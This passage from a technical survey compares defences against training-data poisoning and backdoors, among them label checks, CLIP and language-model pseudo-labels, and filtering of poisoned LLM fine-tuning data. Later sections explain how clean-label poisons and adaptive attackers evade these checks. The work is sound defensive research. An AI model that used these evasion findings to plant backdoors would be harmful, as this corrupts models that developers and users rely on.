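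In a plain label check, every clean image that CLIP misclassifies is a false alarm, so the false positive rate equals CLIP's error rate. If training images are about as difficult as test images, the check would flag about 2,900 clean images on CIFAR-10, 13,000 on CIFAR-100 and 370,000 on ImageNet-1k. CGD's ranking limits these false alarms because it picks out the labels to which CLIP assigns the lowest probability, rather than every label that differs from CLIP's top prediction.

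Asking whether a given label fits is easier than naming the class. VDC, a method from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, puts that question to a multimodal language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words:

1. ChatGPT writes questions about each class, such as whether the object can fly for the label "airplane". VDC adds two general questions, such as a request to describe the image.
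2. InstructBLIP, the multimodal model, answers them for each image.
3. VDC checks the answers against those expected for the given label, using ChatGPT to grade the general ones.
4. It removes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,500 poisons, VDC had an average TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 2.75%, which means it wrongly flagged about 1,250 clean images. The FPR was identical for all six attacks because its models had not trained on the poisoned data and gave the same answers for the clean images. On 100 ImageNet classes, the TPR was 99.9% and the FPR was 1.55%. On ten dog breeds, they were 98.7% and 4.1%.

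Zhu and colleagues also tested false labels without triggers, and the FPR on the dog images was 7.9%. They acknowledge that VDC cannot detect clean-label poisons. It is also much slower than one pass through CLIP. With six questions per image, CIFAR-10 requires 300,000 answers from InstructBLIP and 100,000 gradings by ChatGPT.

### Weak labels for text

Attackers can poison text classifiers in the same way, for instance by inserting a rare word into news reports and labelling them all "World". *PKAD* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a pretrained language model, mainly Google's Gemma-7b, to find texts that don't match their labels. When asked directly for the class, the model was right for only 60.6% of the clean texts in AG News, a set of news reports in four classes.

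PKAD therefore uses the model's internal vectors. Every layer of the network produces a vector for the text, and PKAD chooses the layer in which the classes lie farthest apart. It then measures the distance from each text's vector f to each class:

d_c(x) = √( (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c) ).

Here μ_c is the mean vector of the texts labelled c, and the matrix Σ_c describes their spread around that mean. The formula is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the class varies a lot. Each text's pseudo-label is the nearest class. These pseudo-labels were correct for 88.0% of the clean texts on AG News, and accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 95.1% across six datasets.

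These labels are less independent than CLIP's because the means and spreads come from the suspect labels. Used as a filter, they would also discard between 5% and 25% of the clean texts. PKAD therefore treats them as weak labels and adds a second stage:

1. It trusts the texts whose pseudo-label equals their given label.
2. It ranks the others by d_y(x) − min d_c(x), the extra distance to the given class compared with the nearest one, and marks the top of the list as probably poisoned.
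3. It fits a linear boundary between the trusted and the probably poisoned texts, using the layer that separates these two groups best.
4. It applies the boundary to the whole dataset, updates the poisoned group and repeats until that group stops changing.

The boundary reflects what the poisoned texts have in common, usually the trigger, and PKAD can use it to return a clean text to the training set even if its pseudo-label was wrong. The cutoff in the second step depends on the defender's guess at the poisoning ratio. With the default guess of 3%, PKAD would start from roughly the top 18% of the mismatched texts on AG News, or 2.5% of the dataset.

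With 2% of the texts poisoned, PKAD reduced the success rate of three attacks on AG News from 100% to zero, and that of a fourth, which changes the writing style, from 73.7% to 2.6%. Its FPR stayed at or below 5% on all six datasets, even with weaker language models, though these tended to miss more poisoned texts. PKAD's worst result was 50% on BeaverTails, a set of safe and unsafe chatbot exchanges, against an attack that changes the sentence structure.

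Some of the success rates are rough estimates. Those for TREC, a dataset of questions, are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that Chen and colleagues tested only about ten triggered texts. A rate of zero on TREC is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### Spreading suspicion from a few texts

*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also expands a small set of suspected texts, or seeds, but finds the seeds without an outside model. It trains a classifier on the poisoned dataset for three epochs and averages 1/(1 − p) for each text across the epochs, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the text's given label. This magnifies differences between probabilities close to 1, since p = 0.99 gives 100 and p = 0.999 gives 1,000. The 1% of texts with the highest averages become the seeds.

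SEEP then adds the five nearest neighbours of each suspected text, or seed, in the classifier's final hidden layer, and repeats this for the texts it adds. It stops when the new texts lie in a region where seeds are sparse. SEEP thus uses the clustering of poisoned samples, which causes a label check on the same features to fail.

In the main tests, with 20% of the texts poisoned, SEEP missed at most 0.11% of the poisoned texts in two attacks that insert words or a sentence. It missed up to 9.5% in LWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. It discarded anywhere from almost none to 23% of the clean texts. He and colleagues showed that the choice of seeds is critical. When they averaged p instead of 1/(1 − p), some clean texts became seeds, and in one LWS test SEEP discarded 88% of the clean texts.

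The seeds are also unreliable at low poisoning ratios. If only 0.3% of the texts are poisoned, at least 70% of the seeds will be clean. PKAD's mismatch score would probably provide better seeds in this case, because it doesn't depend on how easily a classifier learns the trigger.

### Checking responses in generated text

Each training example for a chatbot or a translation system has a written response instead of a class label, and many responses can be correct. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RFTC, a method that uses another model's response as the equivalent of a pseudo-label. This reference model can be far smaller than the model the defender wants to train.

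RFTC splits the given response into sentences and calculates the share of each sentence's word pairs that also occur in the reference response. If the lowest share is below a threshold, RFTC treats the sample as suspicious. It scores sentences separately because one malicious sentence would hardly change the average over a long response.

A good translation can use different words from the reference, so many suspicious samples are clean. RFTC groups them by the words in their responses, treats the most scattered group as clean and removes the rest. On two collections of Chinese-English translations with 1% to 5% of the samples poisoned, it caught 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisons, with an FPR of 0.0%. The attacks succeeded 80% to 92% of the time on an undefended Llama2-7B model and never after filtering.

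The grouping works because the attacker adds the same sentence, such as "Get out of my way!", to every poisoned response. If an attacker instead added a political slant in varied wording, the poisoned samples might not form a compact group. The first step would still mark many of them as suspicious, but the second could return them to the training set.

### Re-pairing images with captions

CLIP's own training data has no fixed classes either. An attacker can add a trigger to random images and give them captions about deer, and poisoning 0.01% of the pairs can be enough for the attack to work. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTCCLIP, which periodically gives each image the best-matching caption from a pool of 10,000, without trying to decide which captions are false. It keeps refilling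 the pool with captions from recent batches.

OTCCLIP divides the image into patches and the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and finds the transport plan between them that minimizes the total distance. The distance between a patch and a token is 1 minus their similarity. PGRL and VIBE use optimal transport to distribute images over classes, whereas OTCCLIP applies it within a single image and caption and requires every patch and every token to be matched. It does not limit how many images can be matched to the same caption.

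Suppose an image has two equally weighted patches, a truck and a road. If a caption has the tokens "truck" and "road", with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the matching patches, it scores 0.85, ignoring the entropy term. If the tokens are instead "truck" and "snow", the road patch must be matched to "snow". With a similarity of 0.2 between them, the score falls to 0.55, even though "truck" matches the truck patch as well as before.

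Zhang and colleagues tested OTCCLIP against four backdoor attacks on three datasets. The attack success rate was 0% in eleven of the twelve cases and 0.3% in the other. The researchers also tested attacks that aim to make a model misclassify particular images without a trigger. On the MSCOCO dataset, these succeeded 68.75% of the time with ordinary training, 25% with SAFECLIP and 6.25% with OTCCLIP. SAFECLIP is an earlier method that withholds suspicious pairs from image-text training. At a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, it also withheld more than 70% of the clean pairs.

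OTCCLIP uses the model being trained to assign captions, so unlike CGD it has no independent labeller. It also replaces true captions with approximate ones. This did not reduce average zero-shot accuracy in a test on a million pairs, where OTCCLIP reached 13.1% compared with 10.4% for ordinary training, but both models were very weak. The method has to solve 10,000 small transport problems for each image it re-pairs, which could require too much computation for collections of billions.

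### When the outside labeller fails

Specialised classes are the most obvious difficulty. Xu and colleagues tested CGD against three attacks on 17 datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, CLIP correctly classified only 13.4% of the digits. One attack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image and changes its label, still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. The other two succeeded at most 8.6% of the time, because their poisoned samples could be detected from the classifier's loss.

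Low accuracy alone does not explain the failure. In another test, Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy was 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, and CGD still kept the success rate of every attack at or below 5%. These noisy labels still contained a lot of information, since guessing would be right only 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. On the ten digits, CLIP's 13.4% accuracy is hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. High accuracy does not guarantee that the defence works either. On a set of pet breeds, CLIP was right 87.3% of the time, but the same attack succeeded 12.4% of the time after the defence.

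A labeller may also apply a class name differently from the people who labelled the data. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and whether a sentence in a company report counts as positive or neutral depends on the annotators' instructions. Gemma-7b's direct answers matched only 44.5% of the clean labels in a set of financial sentences, compared with 81.4% for PKAD's distances, which use the dataset's own labels to locate the classes.

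Such errors affect whole classes at once. If CLIP matched the names of ten CIFAR-100 classes to the wrong concepts, their 5,000 images could fill the top 10% of CGD's ranking. CGD would then unlearn ten genuine classes and miss the poisoned samples, which would fall below the cutoff. Before filtering, a defender can check for this by measuring how often the pseudo-labels differ from the given labels in each class. If they differ for nearly every image in a class, a badly worded class description is a more likely cause than an attacker relabelling almost the whole class.

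The labeller may also contain a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested CGD with a backdoored CLIP model, including the worst case, in which the same patch activated the same target class in CLIP and in the suspect dataset. The attack success rate was still only 0.1%. In that case, the classifier's low loss on the patched images exposed the poisons. CLIP's score could not have done so, because a backdoored CLIP would rate "deer" as a very plausible label for the patched truck. A trigger that the classifier learned more slowly might therefore evade both scores, and a defence that relied on CLIP's labels alone would have no second score.

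## Poisoned samples that pass the label check

Even a perfectly accurate labeller cannot detect a clean-label poisoned sample, because the attacker leaves the true label in place and the pseudo-label will match it.

### Two correct labels

Suppose a defender's pseudo-labels are right with probability A for every picture of a deer, with or without a trigger. The check then flags a correctly labelled deer with probability 1 − A, whether or not it is poisoned. Raising A from 0.90 to 0.99 helps the check find mislabelled trucks, but it lowers the share of clean-label poisons flagged from 10% to 1%.

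Guo and colleagues found that PGRL's label check on its own had a TPR of 0.00 against Freq on CIFAR-10 and did little better on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On ImageNette, it caught 2% of the poisons and flagged 5% of the clean images at a poisoning ratio of 5%, compared with 7% and 1% at a ratio of 0.3%.

The poisons are not hard to find with other evidence, such as PGRL's feature-distance weighting. ESTI, which detects poisons by how networks fit each sample, also caught nearly all the Freq poisons in the same tests, with a false positive rate of 1%.

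### Pseudo-labels that return the attacker's label

DBD, ASD and VaB remove the labels of suspected images and have the network predict new ones. If a truck was labelled "deer", the prediction usually corrects the label. But a poisoned image of a deer is already labelled correctly, so the network predicts "deer" again and the image goes back into training with the label the attacker wanted.

Attacks on semi-supervised learning exploit this. The attacker controls some of the unlabelled images that the model's owner collects from the web. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that semi-supervised learning uses pseudo-labels in place of training labels for these images, which makes it vulnerable to attacks that influence the pseudo-labels.

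Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, compared two ways of choosing the images to poison, using CIFAR-10 with "ship" as the target class. When the triggers were on unlabelled images from other classes, two attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, no better than chance. The poisoned images' pseudo-labels gradually came to match their true classes, so the network never learned to connect the trigger with ships.

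Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack succeeded 56.9%, 42.0% and 23.5% of the time in three semi-supervised settings when the triggers were only on pictures of ships. The success rate of DeNeB, one of the two failed attacks, rose from between 8% and 9% to 30.1%, 25.0% and 18.9% when it too used only pictures of ships. Feng and Li add that semi-supervised training may even help the attacker, because its measures against overfitting make the network more likely to respond to the trigger on images of other classes.

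*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) reached the same conclusion with 100 poisoned images, 0.2% of CIFAR-10. DeHiB, an earlier attack, failed in the paper's experiments because the network never pseudo-labelled its poisoned images as the target class.

A defence that discards labels can therefore favour clean-label poisons. DBD discards the labels of half the dataset, so choosing images at random would discard the labels of about 50% of the poisons. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning ratio, DBD discarded the labels of only 30% of the Freq poisons and 51% of the clean images, so it was more likely to treat a poisoned image as trustworthy than a clean one. At the 0.3% ratio it did slightly better than chance, discarding the labels of 64% of the poisons and 49% of the clean images.

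### Removing a distant group of images

VIBE's pseudo-labels have the same blind spot, so Sabolić and colleagues filter the dataset before training starts. They argue that the distortion in a clean-label attack moves its images away from all the clean ones in a self-supervised feature space. The filter looks for such a group without using any labels:

1. Compute a feature vector for every image with the self-supervised encoder.
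2. Connect each image to its 50 nearest neighbours.
3. Divide the resulting graph into communities, groups of images with many connections among themselves. The number of communities is one more than the number of classes, so CIFAR-10 has eleven.
4. Calculate each community's average distance to the others, and find the most distant one.
5. Remove that community if its average distance exceeds 0.275. Otherwise keep everything.

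The filter lowered the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack from 14% to 6.3% (6.0% in the paper's appendix). The table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent. SIG adds a wave pattern to images of the target class, and CLBA is a more recent clean-label attack. CBD is a defence that trains one network to capture the backdoor and a second to avoid what the first learned.

| Defence | Turner and colleagues | SIG | CLBA | Average |
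|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 98.0 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| ABL | 1.3 | 0.1 | 93.4 | 31.6 |
| DBD | 0.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 62.5 |
| CBD | 24.7 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 21.2 |
| ASD | 0.9 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 33.3 |
| VIBE without the filter | 14.0 | 45.0 | 89.3 | 49.4 |
| VIBE with the filter | 6.0 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 |

VIBE gave no protection against CLBA without the filter. With it, VIBE had the lowest average and was the only defence to keep all three attacks below 15%, although ABL and ASD did better against the other two. The averages here are calculated from the individual rates, but Sabolić and colleagues print an average of 12.9% for CBD, which understates VIBE's advantage.

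The filter lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points under SIG and by at most half a point under the other two attacks. Under a patch attack with false labels, clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points and the attack success rate stayed at 0.4%.

Sabolić and colleagues also combined Turner and colleagues' attack with a false-label patch attack in one dataset. VIBE held the success rate to about 2% for each trigger and for both together, while with DBD all of them succeeded more than 99% of the time. This tests both parts of VIBE, since the pseudo-labels have to handle the false-label attack and the filter has to handle Turner and colleagues' attack. But the filter removes at most one community, so if a dataset contained two clean-label attacks with different distortions, one group of poisons might remain.

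The number of poisoned images probably matters too. The attacks on CIFAR-10 poisoned 1,250 images, which is 2.5% of the total and a quarter of the target class. Turner and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 75, and a group that small may not get its own community when eleven communities have to cover 50,000 images. VIBE's tests at lower poisoning ratios used a patch attack with false labels, so they don't show whether this happens with correctly labelled samples.

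The right distance threshold is also uncertain. Values of 0.250 and 0.300 gave almost the same results as 0.275, but again only against a patch attack, where the filter has nothing to remove. A threshold that works for CIFAR-10 could be wrong for a dataset with a genuine but isolated group, such as the ostriches among the birds. An attack with a fainter distortion might also stay close to the clean images. VIBE's weaker result against CTRL, which plants its trigger in the self-supervised features, is consistent with this.

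### Comparing images with verified poisons

The other addition changes what the label means. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has marked a few training images as "poisoned" or "clean". SAGE then predicts this mark for every other image. The prediction doesn't use the class label, so it doesn't matter that the class label is correct.

Let z be the feature vector of the image to be judged and zⱼ that of verified image j. The mark gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The estimated probability of poisoning is

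ĝ = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ cos(z, zⱼ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(z, zⱼ)),

summed over the verified images. This is the share of verified poisons, with similar images counting for more. The number τ determines how strongly the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes the image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

A classifier trained on so few verified images would overfit, so SAGE does not fit any parameters to them. The encoder and τ come from earlier training on CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those of CIFAR-10. That training uses the same formula, with class labels in place of the marks, to predict an image's class from its similarity to a set of reference images. It adjusts the encoder to make these predictions more accurate. Training took about 30 minutes, and scoring all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images took 4 minutes.

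The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean images from each class and two poisons. Suppose the poisons are altered images of frogs and τ is 13, one of the values that training produced. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Image | Similarity to the two poisons | Similarity to the two clean frogs | Similarity to the other clean images | ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
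| Altered frog | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Clean frog | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Clean frog, with no frogs in the clean set | 0.6 | none | 0.2 | 0.95 |

The similarities are exponentiated, so the 18 clean images from other classes have almost no influence. The outcome depends on whether the frog looks more like the altered frogs or the clean ones. If the verified set contains no clean frogs, every frog resembles the altered frogs more than anything else in the set, so SAGE removes clean frogs too.

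This probably explains why the spread of the verified clean images across classes matters more than their number. When Han and colleagues took the same number from each class, two verified poisons were enough to find most of the others, and SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images. When they drew the clean images at random, they needed about five verified poisons to find as many, and SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. A random set of 20 images contains no frogs 12% of the time.

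#### Attacks without a trigger

SAGE's best results are against triggerless attacks that aim to get one particular test image misclassified. Feature collision produces the frogs that resemble an aeroplane in feature space. Bullseye polytope arranges the poisons around the chosen image in that space, and gradient matching makes training on them move the network's weights in the direction the attacker wants. Each attack altered 500 CIFAR-10 images. The ranges cover three strengths of alteration, with 20 trials for each.

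| Attack | Success without defence | Success with SAGE | Poisons found | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 | 769–995 |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 | 832–858 |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 | 827–897 |

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every setting and removed less than 2% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images, or about 270 to 510, were clean. This is more than the 180 to 220 reported for the test of the verified set, and Han and colleagues don't explain the difference.

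Deep k-NN, which compares labels among neighbours, found only 19 to 219 of the 500 poisons in the same tests. Peri and colleagues got much better results with it, but they used the features of a network trained on clean images. A neighbour vote can catch a clean-label poison if the alteration has moved it among images of another class, and evidently most of these poisons had not moved far enough.

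The success rates for gradient matching need some caution. At the weakest alteration, Deep k-NN removed 19 poisons and 186 clean images, yet the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10% and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of the data can hardly explain either change. The defended networks may have had a different training set-up from the undefended ones. If so, that difference would also explain part of SAGE's improvement, but it would not affect the counts of poisons found.

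On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons and also removed 61 clean images. The attack success rate fell from 30% (6 of 20 trials) to 10% (2 of 20).

#### Clean-label backdoors

SAGE was less effective against backdoor attacks. Narcissus optimises a faint trigger without access to the victim's training set. Wicked Oddities uses a known trigger but selects the target-class images on which that trigger works best. Each attack poisoned 10% of the target class, or 500 images. The table gives attack success rates (%) on CIFAR-10.

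| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 27.2 |
| Wicked Oddities, blended picture | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 46.2 |
| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 34.0 |

Clean accuracy with SAGE was between 92.8% and 94.9%. The detector FLARE reduced the success rate of the three Wicked Oddities attacks to 10% or less, but it removed so much data that accuracy fell to about half. SAGE offers the better compromise, although it leaves a backdoor that works between a quarter and half of the time, which is still a serious problem.

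#### The cost of two verified poisons

Collecting the twenty-two images takes more work than the number suggests, because somebody has to find the two poisoned ones. In these tests 1% of the training set was poisoned, so an inspector who missed nothing would have to look at about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a test by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that alter an image and keep its label. At that rate, finding two would take about 1,400 images.

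The inspectors would also pass about twelve poisons as clean. If all the poisons are frogs, roughly 9% of the frogs they approved would be poisoned, and there would be about a one in six chance that at least one of the two "clean" frogs in the verified set is a poison. That poison would then count as evidence that the others are clean. Han and colleagues did not test such errors. SAGE is therefore most useful when the defender already has a few confirmed poisons, for instance from investigating an earlier incident.

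### False labels between similar classes

A sample can also pass the check if its given label and pseudo-label are both wrong in the same way. If a dog looks so much like a cat that its nearest neighbours are cats, an attacker can relabel it "cat" and the pseudo-label will match. The attacker needs only two classes that overlap, without a trigger in the training images or access to the defender's encoder.

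Dey and Islam count how many training samples an attacker could relabel from one class to another without the neighbour check removing them. For every dog in the training set, for example, they calculate the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a label other than "cat". If that share is at most one half, the check would keep the dog if its label were changed to "cat". The number of such dogs is the stealthy-flip count for dog to cat. Computing it takes a few seconds and requires no attack or training run.

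They deleted suspicious images using the trimmed-prototype check on DINOv2's features, trained a new network on the rest, and compared the results with this count. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Stealthy-flip count | AUPRC of the check | Attack success without defence | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.98 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
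| Car to truck | 72 | 0.79 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.79 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.73 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The check completely removed the attack that labelled trucks as deer, because a truck's neighbours make it easy to tell from a deer. In the other three cases, about a quarter of the triggered images still ended up in the target class. For dogs and cats, some of that is ordinary confusion between the two animals.

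The count does not predict how much of an attack will survive. Attacks with counts of 72 and 265 have remaining success rates only 0.3 percentage points apart. Even 265 images are a small part of the 1,500 flips in each attack, so the surviving backdoor cannot come from these images alone. The count also comes from the neighbour check, while the deletions used prototypes. It is best understood as a rough sign that two classes overlap.

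It is also uncertain whether a count of zero is safe. Of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs of classes, 29 have a count of zero, but Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of these. The other three pairs they tested are among the four with the highest counts. The 57 pairs in between have counts from 1 to 43, and none has been tested, so nobody knows whether protection fails gradually in that range or as soon as a single image can pass the label check.

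Computing the count requires correct labels, which a defender with a suspect dataset doesn't have, although the given labels should provide a fair estimate if few are false. The count is also a lower bound, because relabelled dogs that lie close together help one another pass the neighbour check.

### Attackers who know the check

The attackers above did not choose their flips to evade this defence. Dey and Islam also tested one who knows the defender's encoder and score and relabels only images that should escape detection. For trucks and deer, requiring the flips to pass the neighbour check reduced the attack success rate from 99.9% to 0.2%, because no suitable truck images exist.

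The attacker had more choice with dogs and cats. When the attacker chose flips to evade the prototype score, that score detected only 1.4% of them, although it had been the better detector in nearly every earlier comparison. The neighbour score detected 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour score is also harder to evade, since at the same level of stealth the attacker could place only five flips against it, compared with 579 against the prototype score.

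A likely reason is that a dog passes the prototype score if it is even slightly closer to the cat prototype than to the others, but passes the neighbour score only if many actual cats are near it.

Using whichever score the attacker did not expect showed no benefit after retraining. The defender deleted 5% of the data in each case.

| Score the attacker evades | Attack success, defender uses the same score | Attack success, defender uses the other score |
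|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Prototypes | 24.2% | 22.2% |

In the first row, switching made the result slightly worse. In the second, the improvement was too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. Deletion lowered the success rate by only four to five points compared with no defence.

These figures also show that evading the check weakens the attack. Adding back those four to five points gives a success rate below 30% without a defence, compared with 94.7% for the original dog-to-cat attack. Dog images that pass for cats apparently do little to teach the network the backdoor. However, a stronger attacker than the one tested is possible, and Dey and Islam do not claim that their check would withstand one.

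Guo and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of PGRL, the training data and the network architecture. They first considered a clean-label attack with cover samples, meant to evade both of PGRL's components, but the cover samples made the attack fail even without a defence. Its success rate fell from 99% to 2% at a poisoning ratio of 5%, and from 69% to 2% at 0.3%.

A second attack kept the true labels on the poisoned images and used a trigger optimised against PGRL. It succeeded 66% of the time, but the same kind of trigger also worked on networks trained without any poisoned images.

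| Training | Attack success, clean data | Attack success, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| PGRL | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the trigger behaves more like an adversarial example than a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input altered so that an unpoisoned network misclassifies it. The table supports this conclusion, since poisoning added eight percentage points with ordinary training and only two with PGRL. Nearly all of the 66% therefore comes from a weakness the network would have had without poisoning. PGRL may have removed most of the poisons' effect, but differences this small could also arise between training runs.

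The result offers only limited reassurance about PGRL's label check. The trigger could easily succeed without the poisoned images, so the test gives little information about an attacker who has to rely on them. A more informative experiment would allow only triggers that fail on a cleanly trained network and measure how many of the poisoned images PGRL accepts.

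## Detection rate, clean data lost and the retrained model

The true positive rate is a share of the poisoned images and the false positive rate is a share of the much larger clean set, so a defender has to convert both into counts. The table does this for a training set of 50,000 images. The first two rows use the rates that Guo and colleagues measured for PGRL against the Pattern attack at a 5% poisoning ratio and against AdapBlend at 0.3%. The last row assumes the same false positive rate on an unpoisoned dataset.

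| Poisoning ratio | TPR | FPR | Poisons caught | Poisons missed | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2,475 | 25 | 950 | 72% |
| 0.3% | 0.86 | 0.02 | 129 | 21 | 997 | 11% |
| 0% | – | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

For a poisoning ratio r, the poisoned share of the flagged images is

r · TPR / (r · TPR + (1 − r) · FPR).

As r falls, the second term in the denominator takes over, and almost every flagged image is clean.

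The first two rows have nearly the same number of missed poisons, although one has a TPR of 99% and the other 86%. A backdoor's success depends more on how many poisons remain than on what share the defender caught. With 2,500 poisons, a TPR of 95% would leave 125, which is not far below the 150 that give the Pattern attack a 99% success rate.

Papers also use the term "false positive rate" for different quantities. In their tests of SAGE, Han and colleagues use it for the share of removed images that were clean, which was 35% to 51% on CIFAR-10 for attacks without a trigger. These wrongly removed images made up about 1% or less of all clean images. By Han and colleagues' definition, PGRL's rate in the second row would be 89% instead of 2%.

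### Deciding how much to delete

Most detectors produce a suspicion score, so the defender needs a rule for deciding which images to delete. Dey and Islam compare three rules that require the defender to know different things.

A fixed threshold deletes every image that scores above a set value, so the score must mean the same thing on any dataset. The share of disagreeing neighbours comes close, since 0.5 always means that half of the neighbours have another label. With a threshold of 0.5, the neighbour check deleted 2,981 images in the truck-to-deer attack and caught 91.3% of the flips. In the dog-to-cat attack, it deleted 2,728 images and caught only 67.7%. Otsu's method caught 99.1% and 95.7% of the flips, but it also deleted about 4,300 and 4,500 clean images, more than twice as many as the fixed threshold did.

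A defender with verified clean images can instead set the threshold to flag a chosen percentage of them. With 1,000 such images and a threshold that flagged 5% of them, the plain prototype score caught 92.2% of the dog-to-cat flips. At 2%, it caught 74.4%. PGRL's 100 trusted images would be too few to set the threshold this way, because 2% of them is two images, and one more or less would change the estimate by half.

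The second rule deletes a fixed number of images, starting with the most suspicious, so the defender has to guess how many poisons there are. Han and colleagues ran Meta-Sift, a method for selecting clean data, so that it always discarded 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It found at most 105 of the 500 poisons on average. The rule is still useful to researchers for comparing detectors, because if every detector deletes the same number of images, any difference between the retrained networks comes from which images it chose.

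The third rule deletes a fixed share of each class. It suits detectors whose scores are comparable only within a class, such as spectral signatures and SPECTRE. For each class, spectral signatures subtracts the average feature vector μ, finds the direction v in which the remaining vectors vary most, and gives each image the score

((f − μ) · v)².

Poisoned samples are expected to score highly because they stretch the class in one direction. SPECTRE first estimates the class's mean and spread in a way that a minority of poisoned samples cannot easily distort, then rescales the features so that the poisoned samples' deviation stands out.

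Dey and Islam first applied a single cutoff to SPECTRE's scores across all classes in the dog-to-cat attack. This deleted 2,728 images but caught only 23.3% of the poisons. All but one of the poisons were in the "cat" class, while 2,372 of the deleted images were from other classes. Deleting the same number of images from the "cat" class alone caught 80.5% of the poisons.

But a defender doesn't know which class to search, so they have to delete the same share of every class. About 23% of the images labelled "cat" had false labels. Deleting 23% of every class would remove 11,500 images, about 10,000 of them clean, even if the ranking within "cat" were perfect. Searching only the most suspicious class is also risky. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,209 of the 1,500 flipped images were labelled "deer", so searching only that class would miss the other 291, which were spread over other labels.

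### The price of catching 90% of the poisons

Dey and Islam compared detectors by counting how many clean images each one deletes to catch at least 90% of the poisoned images. The trimmed-prototype check uses frozen DINOv2 features, and the other methods use the poisoned network. The loss filter deletes the images on which that network has the highest loss.

| Method | Clean images lost, truck to deer | Clean images lost, dog to cat |
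|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototypes | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | 90% not reached |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | 90% not reached |
| Loss filter | 14,382 | 29,393 |

In the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE caught 84.9% of the poisons and spectral signatures 76.4%, even when they deleted half of every class.

Much of SPECTRE's loss of clean images comes from the deletion rule. In the truck-to-deer attack, about 6,200 images are labelled "deer". Even a detector that ranked the images in every class perfectly, with all the poisons first, would have to delete about 17% of each class to catch 1,350 poisons, and would lose more than 7,000 clean images. SPECTRE lost 8,555, which is not much worse. It also caught about 96% of the poisons at that setting, so comparing it with a method that stopped at 90% is slightly unfair.

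Dey and Islam acknowledge that SPECTRE is roughly competitive with the prototype check when it is given the target class. It then catches 82.8% of the dog-to-cat flips and loses 1,739 clean images. No real defender has that information, and the prototype check doesn't need it. Its scores can be compared across classes, so a single cutoff makes most of its deletions in the class with the false labels. This is a practical advantage of comparing labels, separate from the quality of the features.

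The 90% point is used only for comparison, since finding it requires knowing which images are poisoned. In the retraining experiments, the prototype check deleted as many images as the neighbour check would have deleted at its fixed threshold. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
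| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Trimmed prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Trimmed prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

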